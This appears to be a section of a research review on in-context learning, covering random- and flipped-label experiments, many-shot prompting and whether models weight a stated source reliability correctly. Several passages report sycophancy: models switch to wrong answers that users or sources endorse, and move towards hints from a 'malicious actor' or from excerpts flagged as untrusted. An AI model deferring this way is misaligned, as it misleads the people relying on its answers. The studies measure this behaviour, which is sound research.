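We can't tell from these scores what the demonstrations taught. The demonstrations in a TriviaQA prompt don't contain the answer to the next question, so the model must have learned something else from them. It may have learned how long an answer should be, or only that the task was to answer trivia questions.

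### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the parts of a demonstration separately. They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations. The researchers compared correct labels with labels drawn at random from the possible answers, so that a glowing review was as likely to be labeled "negative" as "positive".

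Replacing the correct labels with random ones reduced performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts without demonstrations. Making every label wrong also often did little harm. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 percent of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, though its classification performance fell by nearly 10 percent.

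Other changes mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the texts in the demonstrations with sentences from an unrelated source, performance usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Demonstrations without labels were generally no better than no demonstrations. In *Seeing the Unseen*, a 2026 study of detecting illicit advertising, a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none.

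Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly convey the kind of text to expect, the set of possible answers and the format. The model then matches texts with answers using what it learned in training.

The same could happen with annotated scores. Ten demonstrations with trust labels might improve a model's answers only by teaching it to choose one of the two documents and reply briefly. Shuffling the trust labels in those demonstrations would show how much of the improvement depends on the scores.

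### The set of possible answers

Demonstrations can make a model too reluctant to give answers they don't include. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models with up to 8 billion parameters short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and asked for the animal. Without demonstrations, several of the models were right at least 90 percent of the time. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", every model recognised at most 12 percent of the dogs, compared with 51 to 86 percent when "cat" and "dog" labels were equally common. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog", Qwen3-8B recognised 42 percent of the dogs, compared with none when all eight labels were "cat".

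Liu then labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, including "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models assigned 42 to 67 percent of their probability to these five words and less than 0.2 percent to "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because an ideal reasoner should learn nothing from varied nonsense labels. But eight nonsense labels are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too, so the result is less of a problem for that account than Liu suggests.

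The models in these experiments were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models showed the same weakness with plain prompts, but in one of them the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points. GPT-4o, a much larger model, did not have this problem in a test by the computer scientist Adrian de Wynter, where demonstrations with only negative labels led to higher average accuracy than a normal mixture of labels.

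Demonstrations sometimes fail to teach a model even which answers are permitted. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested about 20 models on multiple-choice questions with different styles of option labels. Three demonstrations only modestly increased the share of replies that used a permitted label. Most models handled numeric labels almost perfectly, but some did more than 80 points worse with letters or Roman numerals.

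### Evidence that the labels matter

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label experiment in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* and reached a different conclusion. They measured the probability a model assigns to each label as well as its final answer. If random labels reduce a model's confidence in the right answer from 95 to 60 percent, the model still answers correctly, so its accuracy stays the same even though the labels affected its prediction.

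Researchers tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. Wherever demonstrations with correct labels beat guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse. For LLaMa-2-70B, random labels lowered the average natural log-probability of the right answer by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. Correct labels therefore typically gave the right answer about 1.7 times as much probability as random labels on film reviews, and 2.2 times as much on news topics. On a paraphrase task the difference was only 0.04, which means about 4 percent more probability with correct labels.

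Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues found that random labels had so little effect. Min and colleagues used measures that ignored the models' confidence, and they normally used 16 demonstrations, whereas random labels do more damage as the prompt gets longer. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly to random labels. On some tasks the models may also have been close to guessing, so random labels could not have made them much worse.

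Better evidence of learning comes from a task whose answers could not have been in the training data. Two of the researchers collected private messages they had written to each other and asked the models who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the larger LLaMa-2 models did better than the smaller ones. A model may have learned in training that people write in different styles, but it could only have learned from the prompt which style belonged to which researcher.

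A language model may have learned in training that some sources deserve more trust than others. The annotated scores may be unfamiliar, though, so the prompt has to show how they reflect these differences.

### Labels that contradict their usual meaning

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule, which a model can apply only by ignoring the labels' usual meanings.

Wei and colleagues ran their flipped-label experiment on six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label. They graded by the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the flipped demonstrations. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with normal labels to 22.5 percent with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped answer more than three times out of four. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, and the accuracy of small models hardly changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that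 only large models can override a label's usual meaning.

They also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. This removes the labels' familiar meaning without contradicting it. Large models lost little accuracy, while small models lost much more. On some tasks, only the largest models succeeded. For example, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above chance.

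Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, improved learning with unrelated labels, by 9.6 points in the smallest PaLM model. It also made models less likely to follow flipped labels. With flipped labels, the ordinary PaLM models fell as low as 31 percent, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below 50. This matters because most models people use today are instruction-tuned.

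Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp contrast between large and small models. In their experiments, models of all sizes learned flipped labels well enough to give the flipped answer more often than chance. Yet even the largest models were less certain than with normal labels, and the difference stopped shrinking as the number of demonstrations grew. Telling the models about the flip helped at first, but the benefit disappeared with more demonstrations. When the labels were "A" and "B", the models learned both assignments equally well. They learned them more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones.

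The studies disagree partly because they define overriding training differently. Wei and colleagues count a model as overriding its training when most of its answers are flipped. Kossen and colleagues require it to become as confident in the flipped labels as in the normal ones, and no model they tested did. Both standards are useful for annotated scores, because a model might choose the right document under a reversed scale but still give the other too much weight, which would matter whenever the evidence is close.

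*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four of the eight datasets, again graded by the true labels.

| Task | No demonstrations | Eight normal demonstrations | Eight flipped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
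| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time, so it neither ignored nor fully adopted them. Duplicate questions were an exception, as even demonstrations with flipped labels raised accuracy there by 31 points. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations can help for reasons unrelated to their labels.

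Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible on a two-label task. The accuracies support the weaker conclusion that eight demonstrations are not enough. On film reviews, the first flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so more demonstrations might have lowered it further. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, so the flipped demonstrations contradicted that instruction as well as the model's training.

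Fine-tuning is more effective than prompting at changing the meaning of a label. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the start. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting alone did very badly, and methods that changed the model's parameters did much better.

### Copying the labels of similar examples

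A model can respond to labels without learning a general rule. It may instead copy the labels of the demonstrations most similar to the new case, as some of the attention heads described earlier do.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how examples affect models that sort political texts into categories. One dataset contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, sorted into 12 categories. With written definitions of the categories and no examples, Mistral-7B scored 0.548 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the 20 labelled reports most similar to the one being classified raised the score to 0.774, whereas randomly chosen examples made the results worse.

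The researchers then left out the language model and chose the most common label among the retrieved examples. On the two datasets where retrieval helped substantially, this achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement. Most of the useful information was therefore in the labels of similar examples. When they swapped two labels in the demonstrations but kept the texts the same, the model's predictions shifted towards the new labels.

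Mishra and colleagues also swapped the labels' written definitions, so that the definition of a rally might appear under the label "march". Without demonstrations, Mistral-7B mostly ignored the change. On news reports about protests, it followed the new definitions in 10.75 percent of cases and the original meanings of the labels in 55.80 percent. Fine-tuning on the original labels made the models follow the original meanings even more often. Relabelling the demonstrations to match the new definitions made the model follow those definitions much more often.

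For a prompt with annotated scores, this suggests that a written rule with matching demonstrations can work better than the rule alone, at least in small models and when the rule contradicts a familiar meaning. But copying from similar cases is not enough to follow a weighting rule. If the demonstrations include a pair of documents scored 0.9 and 0.3, a model can treat a new pair scored 0.85 and 0.35 the same way. That example would not show it how to treat three documents scored 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, where the answer depends on how the weights add up.

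### Hundreds of demonstrations

More demonstrations could supply more of the cases that a rule has to cover. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that the first systematic study of many-shot prompting, by Agarwal and colleagues in 2024, found substantial improvements with hundreds of demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues found in 2025 that performance kept rising with more demonstrations, especially on tasks with many possible labels.

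It is less clear whether large numbers of demonstrations overcome the usual meaning of labels. Liu credits Agarwal and colleagues with showing that many demonstrations can overcome biases from training. Krishna Kumar cites the same work as evidence that smaller models still struggle. Both may be right, since Agarwal and colleagues obtained their main results with a single model.

More demonstrations also don't always help. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that earlier studies with hundreds of examples sometimes got their best results with fewer than the maximum. *AdapShot* describes a possible reason from Zou and colleagues (2025), who distinguish tasks that a model can solve by finding similar demonstrations from tasks that require it to combine information from all of them. Models handled prompts of 64,000 tokens on the first type, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens on the second.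 Learning the shape of a weighting rule belongs to the second type, because each demonstration reveals only a little about that shape.

*MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models also had trouble using many examples on standard machine-learning tasks, such as predicting an outcome from a table of data. The researchers therefore trained a model further on many artificial prediction tasks with up to 1,024 examples each. Afterwards its accuracy rose steadily as the prompt grew from 8 to 1,024 examples, and with hundreds of examples it matched random forests, a common statistical method. The new model learned each task from its prompt alone, but it needed gradient updates to do this well.

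### A large test with artificial tasks

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, set out to remove the help that models get from familiar language. The tasks used strings of symbols, mazes and similar material. In one, the model has to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. In another, it has to decide whether the second half of a string is the first half reversed. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine such tasks with up to 100 demonstrations, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model. A random 5 percent of the labels were wrong, so even a model that had fully learned a task could score only about 95 percent.

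In seven of the nine tasks, the best average accuracy came with 50 or 100 demonstrations. More demonstrations helped most when the prompt had no instructions. On a task about completing a path through a maze, average accuracy rose from 9 percent with two demonstrations to 77 percent with 100. Nine percent is far below what guessing would score on a yes/no question like this one, probably because de Wynter counted replies in the wrong format as errors and two demonstrations were often too few to convey the format. Part of the improvement therefore came from models using the right format rather than solving the task better.

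Demonstrations could also make up for missing instructions. When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, accuracy started low but came close to that of normal prompts as the number of demonstrations grew. The models must have learned these tasks largely from the demonstrations.

How well the models learned varied widely between tasks that look equally hard. Averaged across models, the best results were 94 percent for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 80 percent for counting zeros, but only 61 percent for recognising a reversed string. On the one task that required a number as the answer, calculating a vending machine balance after a series of purchases, the average never exceeded 16 percent. Simple statistical methods trained on 2,000 examples beat the language models' average on about half of the tasks for which de Wynter tried them.

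The models also did worse when the test cases differed from the demonstrations, for instance when the test cases came from a different range of string patterns. Prompts that had the model reason step by step were often the most accurate, but their accuracy fell about three times as steeply as that of prompts with only demonstrations. This varied widely between models and tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because it relies on statistical regularities in the prompt. If the demonstrations for a weighting rule all use scores between 0.6 and 0.9, the model may not apply the rule correctly to a document scored 0.2.

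### Newer models and reasoning mode

De Wynter excluded models that always reason before answering, but predicted that they would do better and still have trouble with complex tasks and unfamiliar test cases. More recent experiments have had mixed results.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model must work out a hidden map. The researchers place the names of fruits on a grid and move at random from one square to the next, writing down each fruit they pass. From this list and a few examples, the model has to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given one. Models usually fail at this. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even strong hints, such as the size of the grid, did not produce perfect results.

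Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 complete demonstrations in the prompt, each with the fruits in different places so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, though the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations increased. The demonstrations helped even when their grids had a different shape from the one in the question.

In the smaller models whose internal calculations they could inspect, the researchers found that the map was already there without any demonstrations. Adding demonstrations made the models use the map more but did not make it more accurate. This is encouraging for annotated scores, because a model that reads "reliability: 0.9" but doesn't use it in its answer might likewise start to use it after seeing how the score matters in other cases.

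Demonstrations can also overcome associations learned in training in models that process images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used counterfactual images, which contradict those associations. The models gave the correct answers a much higher probability with 16 demonstrations than with none, and on questions about colour the probability came close to 1. The versions of Qwen3-VL with and without reasoning mode were about equally accurate, in both a small and a large model.

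*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* found that turning off reasoning mode in Gemini 2.5 often improved predictions, sometimes drastically. The paper suggests that with reasoning on, the model may rely on faulty written reasoning when its internal calculation would have given the right answer.

Demonstrations can hurt reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave such models worked solutions to similar problems before testing them on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. Every model's accuracy fell, and it fell further with more solutions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions rarely helped strong models without a reasoning mode either, and mainly affected the format of their answers. But the models already had methods for solving these problems, so they had little to learn from the demonstrations.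 The results don't show how well a reasoning model can learn an arbitrary rule found only in the demonstrations.

### What this implies for annotated scores

Language models learn the format and the set of possible answers from demonstrations fairly reliably, often from just a handful. They can also learn a new mapping from inputs to answers, but this depends more on the model, the number of demonstrations and how far the mapping departs from what the model learned in training. A weighting rule is this kind of mapping, since it uses scores to determine how much each piece of information affects the answer.

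The experiments with labels suggest that a scale on which higher is better would be the easiest to learn. It resembles normal labels, so a model would need few demonstrations or none. Arbitrary symbols resemble the labels "foo" and "bar", which capable models learn without much loss in performance. A reversed scale resembles flipped labels and would probably be the hardest of the three. However, training data includes some scales on which 1 is best, so reversing a scale may conflict less with what a model has learned than flipping the label "positive" does.

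Weighting rules are also more complicated than most of these tasks. A model can follow flipped labels once it learns that two words have changed places, but for a weighting rule it has to learn that the score matters, whether higher or lower scores are better, and how much each difference in score should count. The closest comparison is an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which each example was a list of 16 numbers, labelled according to whether a hidden formula put it above or below a threshold. After 16 examples of each kind, the largest Codex model classified new lists correctly about 69 percent of the time, and the smaller ones did no better than 59 percent. Comparing two scores should be easier because it involves far fewer numbers, but a weighting rule can take any form, whereas the hidden formula was always a weighted sum.

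An experiment on annotated scores would need demonstrations in which the correct answer sometimes comes from the first document and sometimes from the second, so that the model cannot succeed by repeating one answer. It should compare these with demonstrations whose scores are shuffled. It should also record the probability of each answer, because a change in weight can be too small to change the model's answer.

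## Do models use a reliability figure that the prompt states?

The simplest prompt with an annotated score contains a question, a source's answer and a figure for how often that source is right, but no demonstrations. Nothing in the prompt shows how to use the figure, so whatever the model does with it must come from its training. Researchers need to know this baseline before they can credit demonstrations with teaching a weighting rule.

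Three studies from late 2026 measured whether models use a stated reliability figure, and the results varied widely. Small models answering exam questions barely responded to the figure, while several larger models used it almost perfectly in a numerical task, provided they could reason first.

### Stated accuracy and wrong answers

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They studied factual sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. They suspected that it is one case of a broader tendency to revise answers in response to claims from many kinds of source.

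The researchers took multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and kept those that a model answered correctly. They then added a sentence in which a source endorses a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to it. The wrong option was always the one that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, picked as most plausible. In one experiment the sentence also gave the source's accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 percent, with wording such as "has a 90% accuracy rate".

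The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. The question and the endorsed answer stayed the same, so the stated figure had an effect. It was also right for the models to follow the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, because they can't detect that a source with a good record is wrong this time.

It is harder to tell whether the effect is the right size. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among nine wrong options, its answer should get a weight of log(9r/(1 − r)), which is 0.81 at 20 percent, 2.20 at 50 percent and 4.39 at 90 percent. Even a source that is right 20 percent of the time is evidence for its answer, since guessing would be right only 10 percent of the time. How often a model should switch to the source's answer also depends on how confident the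 model was in its own, which an adoption rate doesn't measure.

The four models also differ in how readily they accept suggestions. In a further experiment, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had initially got wrong and had the user or a source endorse the correct answer, so that switching was sometimes an improvement. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and Opus 5 only 21 percent. When the prompt attributed the same suggestion to a reliable-sounding expert, reference work or lookup tool, the rates were 98 and 27 percent. The prompts conveyed trustworthiness mostly in words, so these rates don't measure how models respond to a stated percentage. But they show that a model can resist bad advice without being good at judging sources, since Opus 5 rarely followed even the trustworthy ones.

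Telling models to be less agreeable had a similar side effect. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to follow reliable sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models.

To test whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers set 1,000 parameters to zero in each of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose parameters whose removal should reduce agreement with mistaken users. Removing them also weakened the response to reliable sources, some of which the prompt described as correct 90 percent of the time. In the Llama model, a wrong answer from a reliable source gained 6.49 in log-odds before the change and 3.88 after it.

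The change hardly affected learning from demonstrations. Given eight film reviews with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the Llama model labelled a new review correctly 90 percent of the time before the change and 88 percent after it. On news topics, its accuracy went from 42 to 43 percent. Each test had only 100 questions, but the results suggest that accepting a source's claim and learning a label's meaning from examples depend on partly different parameters. If so, a model that responds poorly to a stated reliability might still learn a weighting rule from demonstrations, and one that learns poorly from demonstrations might still respond well to a stated reliability.

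### How far a stated accuracy should move an answer

An experimenter can judge the size of a model's response only if the prompt gives enough information to work out the ideal response. Guo and colleagues use four-choice questions and tell the model that the source is right with probability r and otherwise "chooses uniformly among the three incorrect options".

The ideal rise in log-odds is log(3r/(1 − r)), the weight given earlier for such a source. Suppose the source names option B. If B is correct, the chance of this is r. If another option is correct, the chance is (1 − r)/3, because the source must be wrong and must pick B from the three wrong options. The odds of B should therefore grow by a factor of 3r/(1 − r), the first chance divided by the second.

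For example, a model that would otherwise give B a 40 percent probability starts with odds of 2 to 3. A source with 95 percent accuracy multiplies those odds by 57, raising the probability to 97 percent. A source with 5 percent accuracy multiplies them by 0.16, lowering it to about 10 percent. For a given accuracy, the change in log-odds is the same at every starting probability, so experimenters can average it over many questions.

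Guo and colleagues tested their nine stated accuracies on two small models in reasoning mode, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with 200 questions each. They sampled 200 answers for each combination of question and stated accuracy, and compared the log-odds of the suggested option with and without the hint.

| Stated accuracy | Ideal change in log-odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
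| 1% | −3.50 | +2.83 | +1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

As the stated accuracy rises from 5 to 95 percent, the ideal change rises by 5.89. Qwen's rose by 1.46, about a quarter of that, and Gemma's by 0.40, about 7 percent. Both models moved strongly towards the answer of a source with 25 percent accuracy, which is no better than guessing. They even moved towards the answer of a source that is never right, although that answer must be wrong.

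Testing only one stated reliability could have hidden the problem. At 95 percent, Qwen's change of 3.99 almost equals the ideal 4.04, but the match is a coincidence, because Qwen's change barely varies with the stated reliability while the ideal change varies steeply.

Measuring only how often a model follows the source could also have hidden it. Qwen chose the suggested option 84 percent of the time when the stated accuracy was 5 percent and 94 percent of the time when it was 95 percent. The model follows the suggestion more often as stated accuracy rises, as do the frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested. But on a question where the model would have picked that option half the time without a hint, the ideal probabilities are 14 and 98 percent. The result for frontier models could therefore reflect anything from a nearly ideal response to the stated accuracy to a very weak one.

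### Words had more effect than numbers

Both small models can lower the probability of an option that a source mentions. When the prompt said that a professor thinks the answer is not B, the log-odds of B fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models apparently do not infer that an answer is probably wrong when its source is almost always wrong.

Verbal descriptions of the source also changed the response much more than percentages did. In Qwen, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option by 3.86 when it came from a professor, 2.40 when it came from the user's dog and 0.44 when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The figures for Gemma were 3.42, 2.08 and 0.44. The gap between the professor and the malicious actor is about 3 in both models, while moving from 5 to 95 percent changed the response by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. The order of the three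 sources is sensible, but the dog's hint had too large an effect, since the prompt gave no reason to think that a dog knows the answer.

Warnings worked only in part. Guo and colleagues placed the professor's hint in a passage that looked like a retrieved web page and added that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The warning reduced Qwen's shift from 3.67 to 1.71. (How models choose between documents that carry credibility labels is a separate question, because there the sources compete.)

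The positive shifts may have occurred because training rewarded models for agreeing with suggestions. Guo and colleagues tested this in a very small transformer that answered 800 artificial questions. They first taught it to respond correctly to two sources, one that guessed at random and one that was right about 47 percent of the time. They then rewarded it equally for following either source and penalised it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Afterwards, the transformer moved substantially towards the random source's answers and even more towards the better source's answers.

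In theory, such a reward adds the same amount to the log-odds of every suggested answer, here 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 if training runs to completion. This could explain why a useless source still has influence. It doesn't explain why the stated accuracy made so little difference, because adding a constant would raise the whole curve without flattening it. The researchers also chose a point in training when the network's curves resembled the language models' curves, so the resemblance is weak evidence for this explanation.

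### How much of its own opinion a model keeps

The formula log(3r/(1 − r)) assumes that the model gives its original estimate full weight and adds the source's evidence to it. The small models came close to this. For starting probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, the average effect of a hint was roughly constant, and the relative probabilities of the other options hardly changed. Their responses thus had the form that Bayes' rule predicts, but the effect of a hint was the wrong size.

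*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern. It measures how much of a model's earlier preference between two answers survives when the prompt presents evidence for one of them. An ideal reasoner would keep all of it. The nine models kept between 20 and 65 percent, so a preference of 2 in log-odds would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.3 before the new evidence is added. Presenting the evidence as the output of a tool pushed the model further toward the answer it supported and also made the model discount its earlier preference more.

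The studies measure different things, which may explain why they disagree. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measures the probabilities at the position where the answer appears, while Guo and colleagues count final answers after the model has reasoned. If models do discount their own opinions, a source can have too much influence even when the model interprets the source's stated reliability correctly.

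### A stated precision in a numerical task

In a multiple-choice question, the model has to supply its own starting probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this with the number-series task described earlier, where the prompt contains all the numbers needed for the calculation. The listed numbers are examples of the series, but the prompt has no example of how to use the standard deviation in the description.

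Let m be the mean in the description, c the number of observations that the description is worth, n the number of observations in the prompt and ȳ their average. The best prediction is

(cm + nȳ)/(c + n).

Suppose m is 510 and four observations average 450. If the description gives a standard deviation of 30, c is 4 and the prediction is (4 × 510 + 4 × 450)/8 = 480. With a standard deviation of 10, c is 36 and the prediction is (36 × 510 + 4 × 450)/40 = 504. A model that does not use the standard deviation would make the same prediction in both cases.

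This prediction is the Bayesian reference, the answer of an ideal reasoner who knows exactly what the prompt states. To compare models with it, Nguyen and colleagues measure the description's effective sample size for each model. This is n* − n, where n* is the number of observations the model needs without the description to match its error with the description and n observations. For example, with four observations and the more precise description, the reference has a typical error of about 60/√40 ≈ 9.5. It would need 40 observations to do as well without the description, so the description is worth 36 observations.

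The researchers gave the same 200 problems to six models and ran five of them with and without reasoning mode. They took the median over prompts with one, two and four observations, which gives the reference an effective sample size of 34.6 for the more precise description.

They also ran the control mentioned earlier, in which the descriptions are just as accurate but the prompt states a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. A model that uses the stated figure should then benefit less from the descriptions. The reference's effective sample size falls to 13.7, but stays above 4 because the mean in the description is more accurate than the stated standard deviation implies.

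| Model | Precise description, no reasoning | Precise description, reasoning | Understated precision, no reasoning | Understated precision, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 34.6 | 34.6 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 2.4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 3.0 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 1.0 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34 | 4.1 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
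| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 28 | not run | 8.5 |

(For Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, the figures for the precise description use the reference's error without a description. These two models average long lists so poorly that no number of observations alone brought their error low enough.)

Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the possible benefit from the precise description. With reasoning, the predictions of GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B almost exactly matched the reference's. When the prompt understated the precision in the control, these four models' effective sample sizes fell to between 11 and 15, which confirms that they used the stated figure.

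The models without reasoning used the descriptions but gave them a mostly fixed weight. In a larger run with 2,000 problems, Nguyen and colleagues estimated how much of each prediction came from the description when the prompt had one observation. This share should rise from 50 to 80 to 97 percent as c rises from 1 to 4 to 36. For Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it fell from 82 to 76 to 74 percent, and for gpt-oss-20b it stayed near 50 percent. In the control, the effective sample sizes of GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 fell by about three quarters and a half, respectively, which suggests that both models respond to the stated precision to some extent even without reasoning.

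Reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct calculation. About 2 percent of gpt-oss-20b's replies contained large errors, such as swapping the precision of the description with that of the observations. Olmo 3 7B Think, a small model that always reasons, often repeated the mean from the description and ignored the observations. Its effective sample size was only 6.2. Haiku 5.5 sometimes answered without reasoning when the prompt had a single observation, which accounts for much of its shortfall.

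### The same number in different words

The good results also depend on how the prompt expresses the precision. Nguyen and colleagues tested three other wordings, including "510 ± 30" and "about 510, give or take 30". When models answered without reasoning, the wording strongly affected how much they relied on the description. With c = 1 and one observation, Gemma 4 12B gave the description a weight of 0.34 in the original wording and 1.00 in each of the other three. No wording made any model as sensitive to the stated precision as it should have been.

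Haiku 5.5, the only model tested this way with reasoning, did well when the prompt called the figure a "standard error". When it reasoned, 99 percent of its answers were within 2 of the reference. When the prompt used "±" or "give or take" instead, most of its replies repeated the mean. With c = 1 and four observations, the description should have had a weight of 0.20, but Haiku 5.5 gave it 0.93 with "±" and 0.72 with "give or take".

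These short forms are ambiguous. The "± 30" in "510 ± 30" could mean the spread of the numbers in the series, a margin of error or hard limits, and each meaning calls for a different calculation. A bare label such as "confidence: 0.9" on a document is at least as ambiguous.

### A description that may be wrong

Nguyen and colleagues also tested stated reliability, the probability that a description applies at all. They added a warning that the more precise description had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999.

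An ideal reasoner uses the observations as evidence about whether the description applies, rather than just multiplying the description's weight by 0.9. Suppose the description gives a mean of 510 with a standard deviation of 10, and four observations average 450. An average this far from 510 is unusual but possible, so the probability that the description applies rises from 90 to 94 percent, and the best prediction is 501. If the four observations average 400, the probability drops to 19 percent and the best prediction is 419. A reasoner who kept the probability at 90 percent would instead predict 489.

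Most of the description's remaining value comes from this adjustment. When the description is wrong one time in ten, the reference has an effective sample size of 5.0. If the reference kept the probability that the description is correct at 90 percent regardless of the observations, its effective sample size would be only 0.3.

The researchers ran this test on three models. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 reached 5.0, GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2, so all three must have adjusted the probability. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol reached only about 1.

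The models came close to the reference's prediction much more often when the prompt stated what would be true if the description were wrong. In another version, the prompt said only that the mean would then be "unknown". With a stated reliability of 50 percent, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 mostly gave the description half its usual weight in that version, even when the observations clearly contradicted it. Only 10 percent of GPT-6 Sol's answers and 15 percent of Opus 4.6's were within 2 of the reference's prediction, compared with 90 and 98 percent when the prompt stated the alternative. Part of this difference comes from the standard of comparison, because the reference has to assume an alternative when the prompt doesn't state one, so there is no single correct answer. But a reasoner could still have noticed that the observations made the description less plausible.

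An experiment with verbal rules gave similar results. The prompt described 60 possible rules for sorting messages into two folders, and a note narrowed them to two. The note had a 50 percent chance of being irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues examined predictions made after four sorted messages, in cases where adjusting this probability makes a clear difference. With reasoning, 99 percent of Haiku 5.5's predictions and 87 percent of GPT-6 Sol's were closer to the reference prediction, which adjusts the probability, than to one that kept it at 50 percent. Without reasoning, the share for GPT-6 Sol was 45 percent. The models' ability to use a stated reliability therefore isn't limited to averaging numbers.

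### Reliability learned in training

Nguyen and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a related problem with five unknown quantities. The prompts contained a description but no figure for its reliability. In training, the descriptions were relevant 100 percent of the time for one group of networks, 99 percent for another, and 90 percent for a third.

Without demonstrations, each network weighted descriptions about as heavily as its training data justified. The networks from the 90 percent group gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 even in a test where every description was relevant, and got only 60 percent of the possible benefit there. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the descriptions had become more reliable.

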